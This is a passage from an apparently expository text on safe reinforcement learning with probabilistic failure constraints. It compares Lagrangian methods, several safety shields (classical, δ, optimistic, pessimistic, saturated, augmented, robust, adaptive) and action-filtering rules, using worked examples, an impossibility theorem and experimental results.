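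Belzner and Wirsing look for a deterministic policy and replace the usual update of λ with a rule based on statistical confidence. Their method, PSyCo, gives weight w to the reward and 1 − w to the cost, which corresponds to a price of λ = (1 − w)/w. The learner starts by treating every probability of a safe run as equally plausible. After m safe and n unsafe runs, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(m + 1, n + 1) distribution for this probability. Let C be the part of the distribution above 1 − θ, which is the learner's confidence that the policy meets the limit, and let C₀ be the confidence that the designer requires. Then

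w = max(0, C − C₀) / (1 − C₀).

Below the required confidence, the reward has no weight and the learner only reduces cost. With θ = 0.15 and C₀ = 0.98, even a learner that never violates the constraint needs 24 runs before the reward has any weight. At C = 0.99, the reward and cost have equal weight, so λ = 1.

Belzner and Wirsing tested PSyCo with these settings on a task in which the agent follows a randomly moving particle as closely as possible but may come too close only a set number of times. After 60,000 runs, the share of runs that met the requirement was slightly above the target of 85%. An alternative rule based only on the observed share of safe runs made the agent more cautious than necessary and reduced its reward. In a second task, on a 5 × 5 grid with a moving obstacle, the agent easily exceeded its target of 90%, since reaching the goal quickly also left less time for collisions.

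The confidence values during training are less reliable than they appear, because the runs come from a policy that keeps changing. PSyCo therefore tests the finished policy separately, with its parameters fixed, and some policies in the particle task could still fail this test. Belzner and Wirsing have no proof that the method converges. Because the learner counts every violation, it can also make progress by reducing ten violations in a run to five, which does not help satisfy the probabilistic constraint. Since PSyCo scores policies by a weighted sum of reward and cost, no weight would make the middle action in the three-action example the best.

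### Methods that settle on one policy

Researchers call it last-iterate convergence when the final policy itself approaches the optimum and not only the average over rounds. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* achieves this for randomized policies, in one of its two methods, by adding a small bonus for randomness to the objective and a small penalty on large multipliers. (The other method damps the oscillation by extrapolating from the previous gradient.)

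In the three-action example, with a bonus of 0.1 times the policy's entropy, the best response to λ is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(L/0.1). At λ = 30, the agent takes the risky and safe actions with probability 0.495 each and the middle one with probability 0.009. Its value is 6.99 and its failure probability is 0.0998. These probabilities now change gradually with λ, so λ can settle. However, the policy still randomizes almost evenly between the risky and safe actions.

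The penalty on λ makes the policy less safe. If the designer adds ωλ²/2 to the function minimized over λ, the update stops when P − θ = ωλ instead of when P = θ. With λ = 30 and ω = 0.0001, the policy exceeds the limit by 0.003. The designer has to lower θ to compensate or reduce ω.

Montenegro and colleagues also penalize large multipliers, but they aim for a deterministic policy. Their method adds noise to the actions or parameters of a deterministic controller during training and removes the noise for deployment. The convergence proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy is close to optimal for the given multipliers whenever the gradient of the Lagrangian is small.

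A constructed example shows why deterministic policies can be enough in such problems. Instead of choosing among three actions, the agent chooses a speed u between 0 and 1, with

V = 4 + 12u − 6u² and P = 0.2u.

For a multiplier λ up to 60, the best speed is 1 − λ/60. This speed changes smoothly with λ, so the update no longer jumps between extremes. With η = 40, the distance between λ and its optimum of 30 shrinks by 13% per round. The agent ends up at u = 0.5, with a failure probability of exactly 0.1 and a value of 8.5, and no randomized policy does better.

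Continuous actions alone don't guarantee this. Suppose the value is V = 4 + 6u² instead, so that each increase in speed adds more reward than the last. The best response then jumps from u = 1 to u = 0 at λ = 30, as in the three-action example. The best permitted deterministic policy drives at u = 0.5 and earns 5.5, while the dual value is 7. Gradient domination also fails, because at λ = 30 the gradient is zero at u = 0.5 even though the Lagrangian is higher at u = 0 and u = 1. Deterministic policies are attainable here when extra risk brings diminishing returns, which makes the best value a concave function of the threshold even without randomization.

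Switching off the noise after training can also change the failure probability. Suppose P = 0.4u − 0.2u², and training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the speed. The noise lowers the average failure probability by 0.002, so a controller that exactly meets the limit during training exceeds it by 0.002 afterward. Using less noise reduces the difference but usually makes the gradient estimates less precise.

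## Shielding

A shield checks each action against a model of the environment before the agent carries it out. Its rules don't depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it can protect any agent, trained or untrained. Lagrangian methods can't protect an agent that is still learning, because they increase the penalty for failure only after the policy has failed too often.

A designer can place the shield after or before the agent's choice. A shield placed after the choice works as follows:

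1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The shield looks up whether the model allows this action in the current situation.
3. If so, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the shield replaces it with an allowed one.
4. The environment moves to the next state.

A shield placed before the choice gives the agent a list of allowed actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert between shields placed before the choice and shields placed after it. If the agent randomizes, the paper's shields check the probabilities it assigns to actions, not the action it draws.

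The shield's placement affects learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that if a learner receives no information about rejected actions, it updates its policy as if it had chosen the replacements itself.

A shield can also make a deterministic agent behave randomly when it replaces a blocked choice. When the shields of Heck and colleagues block a choice, they keep only the safest actions and rescale the agent's probabilities for them. If the agent gave all of these actions zero probability, the shield picks one of them uniformly at random. A designer who wants determinism has to specify a fixed order for breaking such ties.

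### Zero risk

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the classical shield in 2018. It needs the lowest achievable failure probability P*(s) for every state. Write

P*(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) P*(s′)

for the failure probability if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. The classical shield allows a in s only if P*(s, a) = P*(s), which means that the action adds no avoidable risk.

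A shield is safe if every agent that uses it has P(s₀) ≤ θ, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose own policy satisfies this bound. For θ = 0, the classical shield is both, provided that some policy has zero risk.

In a state with P* = 0, every allowed action has P*(s, a) = 0 and so leads only to states with P* = 0, as in the earlier argument for a threshold of zero. The agent therefore never reaches a failure state.

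The shield is maximally permissive because it blocks an action only if that action leads, with positive probability, to a state where even the safest policy may fail. A policy that ever selects such an action has P(s₀) > 0 and violates the constraint, so the shield never blocks a policy with P(s₀) = 0.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) calls the assumptions behind these guarantees quite restrictive. Many later papers relax them, for example by looking a few steps ahead in a simulator or learning a model of the environment.

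For θ > 0, the classical shield is still safe but no longer maximally permissive. It allows the taxi driver only to go slow, which earns 2, although a policy that meets θ = 0.1 can earn 11.

### Why local checks don't limit the total risk

Jansen and colleagues proposed a less strict shield in 2020. Their δ-shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and allows an action if

δ · P*(s, a) ≤ P*(s).

With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain.

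An example from Heck and colleagues shows the problem with this rule. The agent passes through three states in a row unless it fails first. In each of the first two, it chooses between a safe action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. In the third, it fails with probability 0.1 whatever it does. P* is therefore 0.1 in all three states. Taking the risky action once gives a total failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, and taking it twice gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271.

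Under a threshold of θ = 0.2, the agent may take either risk but not both. But the δ-shield compares the same two numbers, 0.19 and 0.1, in both states. It allows both risks for δ up to about 0.526 and blocks both for any larger δ. No δ lets a deterministic agent choose either risk while preventing it from taking both, because the check in the second state does not depend on what happened in the first.

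A shield can be too strict or too permissive even when there is only one decision. In the three-action example, P*(s₀) = 0, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks the middle action, although its failure probability of 0.08 is within the limit of 0.1. If the safest action instead failed with probability 0.1, then δ = 0.5 would allow an action that fails with probability 0.2, twice the limit.

An additive version of the δ-shield limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio. It allows some risk where P* = 0, but it has the same weakness. One fast taxi ride adds a risk of 0.02. A shield that permits this increase lets the driver go fast on every ride, which leads to a failure probability of 0.2.

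### The impossibility theorem

A shield can remember the run so far. Even so, Heck and colleagues prove that for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

Their example has five states. The start state s₀ leads to s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. In both of these states, the agent chooses between a safe action, which leads to a harmless final state, and a fatal action, which always leads to failure. The probability of failure from the start, P(s₀), may be at most θ = 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of s₁ and s₂ has P(s₀) = 0.5 and is feasible, but a policy that takes it in both has P(s₀) = 1 and is not.

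Suppose a shield is both safe and maximally permissive. If the agent always takes the fatal action, the shield must interfere in s₁ or s₂ to be safe. Suppose it interferes in s₁. It must then also interfere in s₁ with a second agent that takes the fatal action there and the safe action in s₂, because the shield receives the same information in both cases, namely that the run went from the start to s₁ and that the agent proposes the fatal action. But the second agent's policy is feasible, so the shield isn't maximally permissive. If the shield interferes in s₂ instead, the same argument applies with the two states exchanged.

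Randomizing the replacement doesn't help, because a shield that allows the fatal action 90% of the time still changes a feasible policy. The proof also works for other thresholds if the probabilities are changed. With θ = 0.1, for example, the start could lead to s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.1 each and otherwise end the run safely.

The conflict is the one between c and d, where two states share an allowance that is large enough for only one of them. A limit on P(s₀) depends on what the agent would do on every branch, while a shield observes only the branch that the run takes. At θ = 0 there is no allowance to share, which is why the classical shield can have both properties. A component that could read the agent's whole policy could calculate P(s₀) and leave every feasible policy alone. (Filters that estimate the current policy's own risk, discussed in the next section, use information of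 this kind.)

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield requires an assumption about the branches it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the best case and one for the worst.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all other branches. It adds up the avoidable risk on the observed one:

incurred risk = Σ wₖ [ P*(sₖ, dₖ) − P*(sₖ) ].

Here dₖ is the agent's choice at step k, which may be randomized, and wₖ is the probability that the run reaches step k by the path it took. The sum includes the choice under review. The shield allows that choice if the incurred risk is at most θ − P*(s₀).

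The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on all other branches. Let P⁺(s) be the highest failure probability of any policy from s, and define P⁺(s, d) in the same way as P*(s, d). The shield adds up how much danger the agent has avoided:

incurred safety = Σ wₖ [ P⁺(sₖ) − P⁺(sₖ, dₖ) ].

One shield allows a choice if the incurred safety is at least P⁺(s₀) − θ. When either shield blocks a choice, it substitutes the safest actions.

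In the example with three states in a row, P* is 0.1 in every state and P⁺ is 0.271, 0.19 and 0.1, respectively. Suppose θ = 0.2 and the agent chooses the risky or the safe action in the first state with equal probability.

- The incurred risk is ½ · 0.19 + ½ · 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045. The limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.
- The incurred safety is 0.271 − (½ · 0.271 + ½ · 0.19) = 0.0405. The requirement is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks it.

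If the agent takes the risky action in the second state regardless of the coin toss, its failure probability is ½ · 0.271 + ½ · 0.19 = 0.2305, above the threshold. The optimistic shield allows this because the incurred risk is 0.0855 after heads and 0.09 after tails, each below the limit of 0.1. The pessimistic shield replaces the coin toss with the safe action, which raises the incurred safety to 0.081. The agent may then take the risky action in the second state, with a failure probability of 0.19.

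The optimistic shield is maximally permissive. The avoidable risks on all branches of a policy are nonnegative and add up to at most P(s₀) − P*(s₀), so the risk on a single branch can't exceed this total. A feasible policy therefore never reaches the limit. But the shield guarantees only that the choices on each run could have come from some feasible policy. This guarantee can be weak. If the start state leads to 100 states, each with probability 0.01 and each with a fatal action available, then under θ = 0.01 the optimistic shield allows all 100 fatal actions, and an agent that takes them is certain to fail.

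The pessimistic shield is safe by a symmetric argument. The danger avoided on one branch is at most P⁺(s₀) − P(s₀), so once it reaches P⁺(s₀) − θ, the whole policy must be within the limit. The shield interferes only while the choices so far could belong to an infeasible policy. In the five-state example, they always could when the agent proposes a fatal action, so the shield blocks that action in both s₁ and s₂.

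### Saturated shields

Other safe shields fall between these extremes and divide the permitted risk among the branches in advance. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more. In the five-state example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in s₁ and another allows it only in s₂. For agents that randomize, each number p from 0 to 1 also gives a saturated shield that allows the fatal action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂.

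Every saturated shield allows all the policies that the pessimistic shield allows, and usually more. Every feasible policy also passes through at least one saturated shield unchanged. But given two different saturated shields, neither is more permissive than the other, because each allows policies that the other blocks.

Saturated shields exist for every MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no procedure for finding one. If the agent can never return to an earlier state, a designer can compute a saturated shield by linear programming.

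Saturation concerns only P(s₀). A shield that reserves the whole allowance for s₁ lets an agent in s₁ fail with probability 1, so a designer who wants a limit in every state has to impose that limit separately.

### Building a shield from experience

Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step. The offline method begins with the classical shield and a log of situations in which an agent made a choice. It goes through the log in order:

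1. Add the next logged choice, together with the choices that led up to it, to the allowed ones.
2. Calculate the highest P(s₀) that any agent could reach behind the enlarged shield. This takes a backward pass that picks the most dangerous allowed choice in each recorded situation and uses P* wherever the record ends.
3. Keep the addition if this figure is at most θ. Otherwise discard it.

In the five-state example, if the log starts with the fatal action in s₁, that action raises the worst case from 0 to 0.5, and the shield keeps the action. Also allowing the fatal action in s₂ would raise the worst case to 1, so the shield rejects that action. All of the shield's decisions about logged choices match those of some saturated shield.

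The order of the log can lower the agent's reward, because the method accepts whichever risks come first. In the knapsack example with three states and θ = 0.05, if the log begins with the risk in state 1, there is no room left for the risk in state 2 or state 3, and a deterministic agent earns 3. If the log began with state 2 and then state 3, the agent would earn 5.33. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering out less useful choices beforehand, but their method itself doesn't use reward.

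The online method needs no log. It starts with the classical shield, and after each run it tries to add the choices that the agent proposed. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, and the agent can make that choice only in later runs.

The shield updates only at the end of a run because updating immediately would make it unsafe. Whether a run reached s₁ or s₂, the shield would accept the fatal action there because it would not yet have recorded anything about the other state. The agent that always takes the fatal action would therefore pass unchanged, with P(s₀) = 1.

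A memoryless shield ignores the history, so it always allows or always forbids a given choice in a given state. It takes up less memory and learns from fewer examples, because each decision applies however the state was reached. But it can't distinguish a first risk from a second.

### Experiments with constructed shields

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a battery-powered device that must serve requests before it runs out of power (797 states), and two drone delivery tasks (1,859 and about 87,000 states). For each task, they used three thresholds and three agents: a greedy one that ignores safety, a timid one that prefers safe choices, and one that chooses at random.

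The following results are for the greedy agent. Each entry gives the failure probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Task | θ | No shield | Classical | Additive δ | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Battery | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; ≈100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% | 0.044; 84% |
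| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; ≈100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% | 0.054; 24% |
| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0.197; 73% | 0; 16% |

The additive δ-shield tends to behave either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. It exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and threshold. In the large drone task it stayed within the limit and interfered less than the safe shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

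The pessimistic shield allowed about as little as the classical one in every task. The optimistic shield allowed almost everything in most tasks. With the random agent in the large drone task, its failure probability was about 0.78 under every threshold, including 0.01. The multiplicative δ-shield acted exactly like the classical shield because all four tasks have a risk-free policy, so the experiments don't test how it performs when some risk is unavoidable.

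The constructed shields depend on the agent repeating itself. With the random agent in the small drone task at θ = 0.2, the offline shield left 72% of choices unchanged, no more than the classical shield, while the memoryless shield left 81% unchanged. A random agent rarely produces the same history twice, which probably explains why recording whole histories helped little. In the battery task with the random agent at θ = 0.2, the memoryless shield allowed nearly all choices and the offline shield allowed 84%.

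Some of the failure probabilities are not comparable. The researchers calculated most of them exactly but estimated those for the optimistic and online shields from simulated runs of 50 steps, which miss later failures. In the battery task, the optimistic shield left almost all of the greedy agent's choices unchanged, yet the reported failure probability is 0.16 with the shield, compared with 0.479 without it. For the online shield, the proof of safety is better evidence than the measured figures. The experiments also measured how often the shields interfered but not how much reward the agents earned.

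Shielding was fast enough for many uses. With the greedy agent at θ = 0.2, one processor core handled 2,200 to 2,900 choices per second with the classical shield, including the simulation. The offline shield handled 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. Longer runs slow the online shield, which in the small drone task went from 2,200 choices per second with 10-step runs to 300 with 200-step runs. The three constructed shields needed 26 to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most 14 for the others. Offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 logged steps, except with the greedy agent in the small drone task.

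### Letting the agent divide the risk

The impossibility theorem applies to agents that propose an action and reveal nothing about their plans for other branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield that enforces the rule for risk allowances, so the agent must also declare the next allowance for every possible successor. In the five-state example, an agent at the start can declare an allowance of 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. Both feasible plans remain available, and the declared allowances identify which one the agent is following.

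As before, no allowance may fall below P*, so the designer has to compute P* first. Ordinary value iteration approaches P* from below, so if it stops early, the agent could commit to a level of safety that no policy can achieve. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use methods that compute an upper bound β on P*. These methods also guarantee that in every state some action has an expected next value of β no higher than the current one, so the agent always has an allowed action.

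After this preparation, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent in the enlarged model. The paper proves that every policy in this model whose choices depend only on the state and the allowance satisfies P(s₀) ≤ θ, so the limit also holds during training. The designer must know the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but not the rewards.

If β equals P*, an optimal policy behind the shield also solves the constrained problem with a discounted reward and an undiscounted failure probability. If β is only close to P*, the policy's value is close to the optimum, provided that some policy keeps P(s₀) strictly below θ. Without that margin, even a tiny error in β could put β(s₀) above θ, and the designer couldn't build the shield.

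The paper also proves that an optimal policy in the enlarged model is deterministic, but the agent can still act randomly, because a single choice in this model can be a mixture of two original actions. In the three-action example with θ = 0.1, one available choice is to toss a fair coin between risky and safe, and the optimal deterministic policy makes that choice and earns 7. If the designer removes all mixtures from the available choices, the agent takes the middle action and earns 6.

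Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents on six tasks with the learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). In a streaming task with θ = 0.001, the agent could fill a data buffer quickly in at most half of the 40 steps. θ was 0.05 in two grid tasks with bombs, and 0.01 in two grid tasks with a bridge over lava and in a version of Pac-Man. The shield for Pac-Man used a model that left out the coins, which don't affect safety, but still had more than 100,000 states.

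The shielded agents met the limit throughout training. They came close to the maximum expected reward of 1 in the four grid tasks. They learned somewhat more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridges, where the unshielded agent took the short, dangerous route.

Two methods without a shield, a Lagrangian version of PPO and constrained policy optimization, learned to stay within the limits but earned much less reward. The researchers suspect that such methods converge slowly under strict limits. When they relaxed the limit to 0.5, constrained policy optimization found the optimal policy in the streaming task and the first bomb task, but took far longer than the shielded agent. The Lagrangian method converged in neither task. In the second bomb task and on both bridges, neither method converged within a million steps. The shield has an advantage in this comparison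 because it uses the true transition probabilities for everything related to safety, while the other methods have to learn about danger from their own failures.

### When the transition probabilities are unknown

A shield built on wrong probabilities can fail without warning. In a constructed variant of the taxi example, a designer estimates the crash risk of a fast ride as 0.01 instead of the true 0.02. If the allowance is 0.1 before a fast ride, the shield computes the allowance after it as (0.1 − 0.01)/0.9 = 0.1. The allowance never shrinks, so the driver goes fast on every ride, and the true failure probability is 0.2.

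*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimate with a set of possible transition probabilities. An action and its declared allowances are acceptable only if the expected next allowance stays within the current one for every member of the set. Suppose the taxi's designer knows that the chance of another ride is 0.9, but knows only that the crash risk lies between 0.01 and 0.03. The robust shield then uses 0.03 as the crash risk for each fast ride, so the driver can go fast three times before the first slow ride, compared with six times if the risk were known to be exactly 0.02.

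The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, this shield admits exactly the policies that are safe for the whole set. If the set comes from sampled data and contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the safety guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence. As more data shrink the set, the best admissible policy approaches the true constrained optimum. In the paper's experiments, the robust shields kept the agents safe and rewards rose with the number of samples, whereas agents using a shield based on point estimates sometimes violated the limit.

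Narrow sets need a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on estimation errors, estimating one crash probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 observed rides. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that collecting the data first leaves the agent unprotected in the meantime.

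The adaptive shield changes while the agent learns. The designer knows the states and the possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities. While the current shield restricts the agent's actions, a program counts the observed transitions and uses the counts to estimate these probabilities. A model checker periodically computes a new shield from the updated estimates, which can be single numbers or intervals.

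With intervals, the designer has to choose how to treat uncertainty. Suppose that an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but if it blocks an action from the beginning, the agent never collects the data that could show the action to be harmless. The optimistic shield keeps exploration going and accepts more danger early on. (This use of "optimistic" concerns the model's probabilities, not the agent's behavior on other branches.)

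Even with perfect estimates, this shield would not enforce a limit on P(s₀). It allows an action if the agent could afterwards stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is close to the best available. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the shield ignores the risk already taken on the way to a state. With θ = 0.1, it would never stop the taxi driver from going fast, because each fast ride on its own adds a risk of only 0.02, and the total would again reach 0.2. The adaptive shield needs much less prior knowledge than the augmented one, but it has the same weakness as the δ-shield.

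### What a shield leaves of the reward

If a shield gives each state a fixed list of allowed actions, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. The Bellman argument then applies, so one deterministic stationary policy has the highest value from every state among all policies the shield allows. The probabilistic constraint removed this guarantee, and the shield restores it by fixing in advance how risk is allocated across states. The same holds for shields with memory if the state includes the shield's memory.

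This policy is the constrained optimum only if the shield allows that optimum. The classical shield always allows it for θ = 0. For higher thresholds, whether the optimum is allowed depends on the shield, as the example with a, c and d shows. For runs that start in a with θ = 0.1, the best attainable values are as follows.

| Shield | Best V(a), deterministic agent | Best V(a), randomizing agent | Can P(a) exceed θ? |
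|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.8 | 3.8 | No |
| Pessimistic | 3.8 | 4.1 | No |
| Saturated | 6.65 | 6.8 | No |
| Augmented | 6.65 | 6.8 | No |
| Optimistic | 9.5 | 9.5 | Yes, up to 0.145 |

All saturated shields do equally well here only because c and d offer the same rewards. If the risky action in d earned 5 instead of 10, a saturated shield that reserves the allowance for c would let a deterministic agent earn 6.65, while one that reserves it for d would let the agent earn only 4.275. Some saturated shield always permits the constrained optimum, but the designer would have to know the optimal policy already to pick that shield. The augmented shield leaves this decision to the agent, which can learn from its rewards where risk is worth most.

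The pessimistic shield can be less restrictive than in this table. It does well when the run has a single main branch and the agent can act safely early on. The taxi's highest possible failure probability is 0.2, so under θ = 0.1 the driver needs an incurred safety of 0.1, which one slow ride at the beginning provides. The driver may then go fast for the rest of the shift. This policy earns 11, as much as the best randomized policy, with a failure probability of 0.1.

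A deterministic agent with the augmented shield can still reach the constrained optimum if the process offers enough later decisions to use up the allowance, as it does in the taxi example. The agent's next action then depends on both the state and the remaining allowance, so an engineer needs both to explain why the taxi slowed down.

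## Choosing the best action among those that look safe

Whether a shield allows an action depends on what it assumes about the agent's later behavior. An agent that estimates its own failure probability can use its current policy instead of a best or worst case. For a policy π, let

P(s, a; π) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) P(s′; π)

be the failure probability if the agent takes action a once in s and then follows π. Let V(s, a; π) be the value of doing the same. The filtering rule picks a new action in every state s:

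1. If some actions have P(s, a; π) ≤ θ, take the one among them with the highest V(s, a; π).
2. If no action qualifies, take the one with the lowest P(s, a; π).

This rule is almost a literal statement of what Lee and colleagues want. It needs no multiplier or extra memory and always produces a deterministic stationary policy. In the three-action example with θ = 0.1, it picks the middle action, which no value of the multiplier λ can select.

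Related earlier work includes a 2005 method by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki for learning under a limit on risk, and a 2020 method by Gabriel Kalweit and colleagues that builds constraints into deep Q-learning, which estimates action values with a neural network. Lee and colleagues note that the 2005 method looks for deterministic policies but doesn't require them to be optimal in every state. The 2020 method appears to address nearly the same problem as theirs, but its examples don't show the instability described below. They add that a lucky choice of learning settings can make the instability look like ordinary noise, especially when a function fitted to data replaces exact values.

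### The fixed-point property

Dynamic programming applies the rule repeatedly. Lee and colleagues write one round as an operator that takes the current estimates of V(s, a) and P(s, a), uses the filtering rule to choose a policy π′, and computes new estimates by looking one step ahead:

V′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, π′(s′))

P′(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) P(s′, π′(s′))

In a terminal state, the estimates keep their known values, so P is 1 in a failure state.

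A fixed point is a pair of estimates that this operator leaves unchanged, and the procedure can't converge without one. If every run ends, the estimates at a fixed point are the true values of the policy that the rule selects, so the rule keeps selecting that policy. Lee and colleagues' fourth requirement is that the optimal policy's values form a fixed point.

Without a constraint, the corresponding operator always has exactly one fixed point. With the filter, it may have none.

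### An example in which the rule never settles

In the example of Lee and colleagues, the agent moves along a line of four positions, in this order: a failure state X, s₁, s₂ and a goal G. In s₁ the agent chooses L, towards X, or R, towards s₂. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p and in the opposite direction otherwise. From s₂, where it has no choice, it returns to s₁ with probability p and reaches G with probability 1 − p. Every step earns a reward of −1.

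Take p = 0.7, θ = 0.85 and γ = 0.95. The two deterministic stationary policies compare as follows.

| Policy | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | P(s₁) | P(s₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | −1.59 | −2.05 | 0.886 | 0.620 |
| Always R | −2.99 | −2.99 | 0.588 | 0.412 |

L has the higher value because it usually ends the run at once, and a failed run costs nothing further. (A car that crashes early to save driving costs exploits the same flaw in the reward.)

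We apply the filtering rule in s₁, starting from "always R". The table gives the failure probability and value of taking each action once and then returning to the current policy.

| Current policy | L: P and V | R: P and V | Rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | 0.82; −1.85 | 0.59; −2.99 | L |
| Always L | 0.89; −1.59 | 0.73; −2.37 | R |

Under "always R", both actions meet the limit, so the rule picks L for its higher value. Under "always L", the failure probability of L is 0.89, which is too high, so the rule goes back to R. L then looks safe again, and the two policies alternate forever. This happens because the risk of L changes with the policy that follows it, while the limit stays the same. Lagrangian relaxation can produce a similar alternation, but there the changing multiplier causes it.

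The difference comes from runs that return to s₁. After playing L, the agent returns with probability 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. Its failure probability is then 0.588 if it plays R from then on and 0.886 if it keeps playing L. The estimate under "always R" is therefore too low by 0.21 · (0.886 − 0.588) ≈ 0.063 for an agent that keeps playing L.

The rule alternates when 0.824 ≤ θ < 0.886. It settles on R for lower thresholds and on L for higher ones. The range of thresholds where it alternates is at most about 0.066 wide for any p between 0.5 and 1, so tests at a few widely spaced thresholds could easily miss the problem.

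The range of θ over which the rule alternates can be much wider in other processes. In the taxi example, a fast ride has a direct crash risk of 0.02. If the driver currently always goes slow, one fast ride has a failure probability of 0.02, and the rule chooses it when θ is at least that high. If the driver always goes fast, the failure probability is 0.2. The rule therefore alternates between the two policies whenever 0.02 ≤ θ < 0.2. The advantage of the better-paid action in this example doesn't come from ending the run sooner.

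### Each policy is optimal in one state

Starting in s₂, "always L" solves the single-start problem because its failure probability of 0.620 is within the limit θ = 0.85 and it earns more than "always R". Starting in s₁, "always L" exceeds the limit, so "always R" solves the problem as the only feasible deterministic stationary policy. Lee and colleagues use these figures to prove that a policy that solves the constrained problem for one state needn't solve it for another.

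The filtering rule fails to converge even though the uniform problem has a deterministic stationary solution. Only "always R" keeps the failure probability within θ from both states, so it is the solution. The rule reaches this policy every second round and leaves it each time.

The limit leaves room for more reward if the policy needn't be deterministic and stationary. Suppose the agent plays L with probability x on every visit to s₁. Solving the Bellman equations for P gives

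P(s₁) = (0.3 + 0.4x) / (0.51 + 0.28x),

which equals 0.85 at x ≈ 0.824. The value from s₁ is then about −1.76, compared with −2.99 for "always R". The failure probability from s₂ is 0.595, so this randomized policy also meets the limit in both states.

A deterministic agent with one bit of memory does nearly as well. It plays L on its first visit to s₁ and R on every later visit. Its failure probability from s₁ is 0.82 and its value is −1.85, the same figures the filter calculated for L under "always R". The filter's estimate was accurate for a policy that takes the risk once, but the rule replaced R with L on every visit.

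### Assuming a fixed continuation

The alternation stops if the filter evaluates an action using the same continuation in every round. An obvious choice is the safest continuation, which some of the shields use. The failure probability of L is then P*(s₁, L) = 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.412 ≈ 0.82, so the filter always admits L. The agent always prefers L, so the procedure immediately settles on a policy whose true failure probability, 0.886, violates the constraint.

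With the most dangerous continuation, L has a failure probability of 0.886 and R 0.734. The filter blocks L permanently, and the agent plays R. If an action's failure probability is at most θ even when the agent behaves as dangerously as possible afterwards, it is at most θ under any policy. This filter is therefore safe in every state where some action passes. But it can be very strict. For example, it would keep a driver off a coastal road because a reckless driver could steer off a cliff there, even if the actual driver never would.

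*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2022) gives an example where a policy-independent quantity works well. For constraints that must hold with probability 1, it shows that the smallest budget needed to act safely is the smallest fixed point of a Bellman-like operator. This minimum depends on what the agent could achieve, so it stays the same when the agent's preferred action changes. Stationary policies are not sufficient for this problem, so the controller tracks its current budget as a single number.

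### Settling on an unsafe policy

The filtering rule can alternate only if runs can return to an earlier state. If they can't, the last decisions settle first because they don't depend on later ones, then the decisions just before them settle, and so on back to the start. Including the time step in the state of a fixed-length problem prevents runs from returning to an earlier state. However, the policy that the rule settles on may still violate the uniform constraint.

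State a has a direct failure risk of 0.05 and otherwise leads to c. With θ = 0.1, the risky action in c is allowed and the rule selects it, so the failure probability from a is 0.145. This exceeds the limit, but a has only one action, so the rule selects it as the least risky. The resulting policy is a fixed point, even though the safe action in c would have satisfied the limit from both states.

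Suppose the agent in a can also stop safely for no reward. Under the rule, it still takes the risky action in c, so continuing from a would have a failure probability of 0.145. This exceeds the limit, so the agent stops. Every state now meets the limit, but V(a) is 0. If the agent took the safe action in c, it could continue from a with a failure probability of 0.05 and a value of 3.8.

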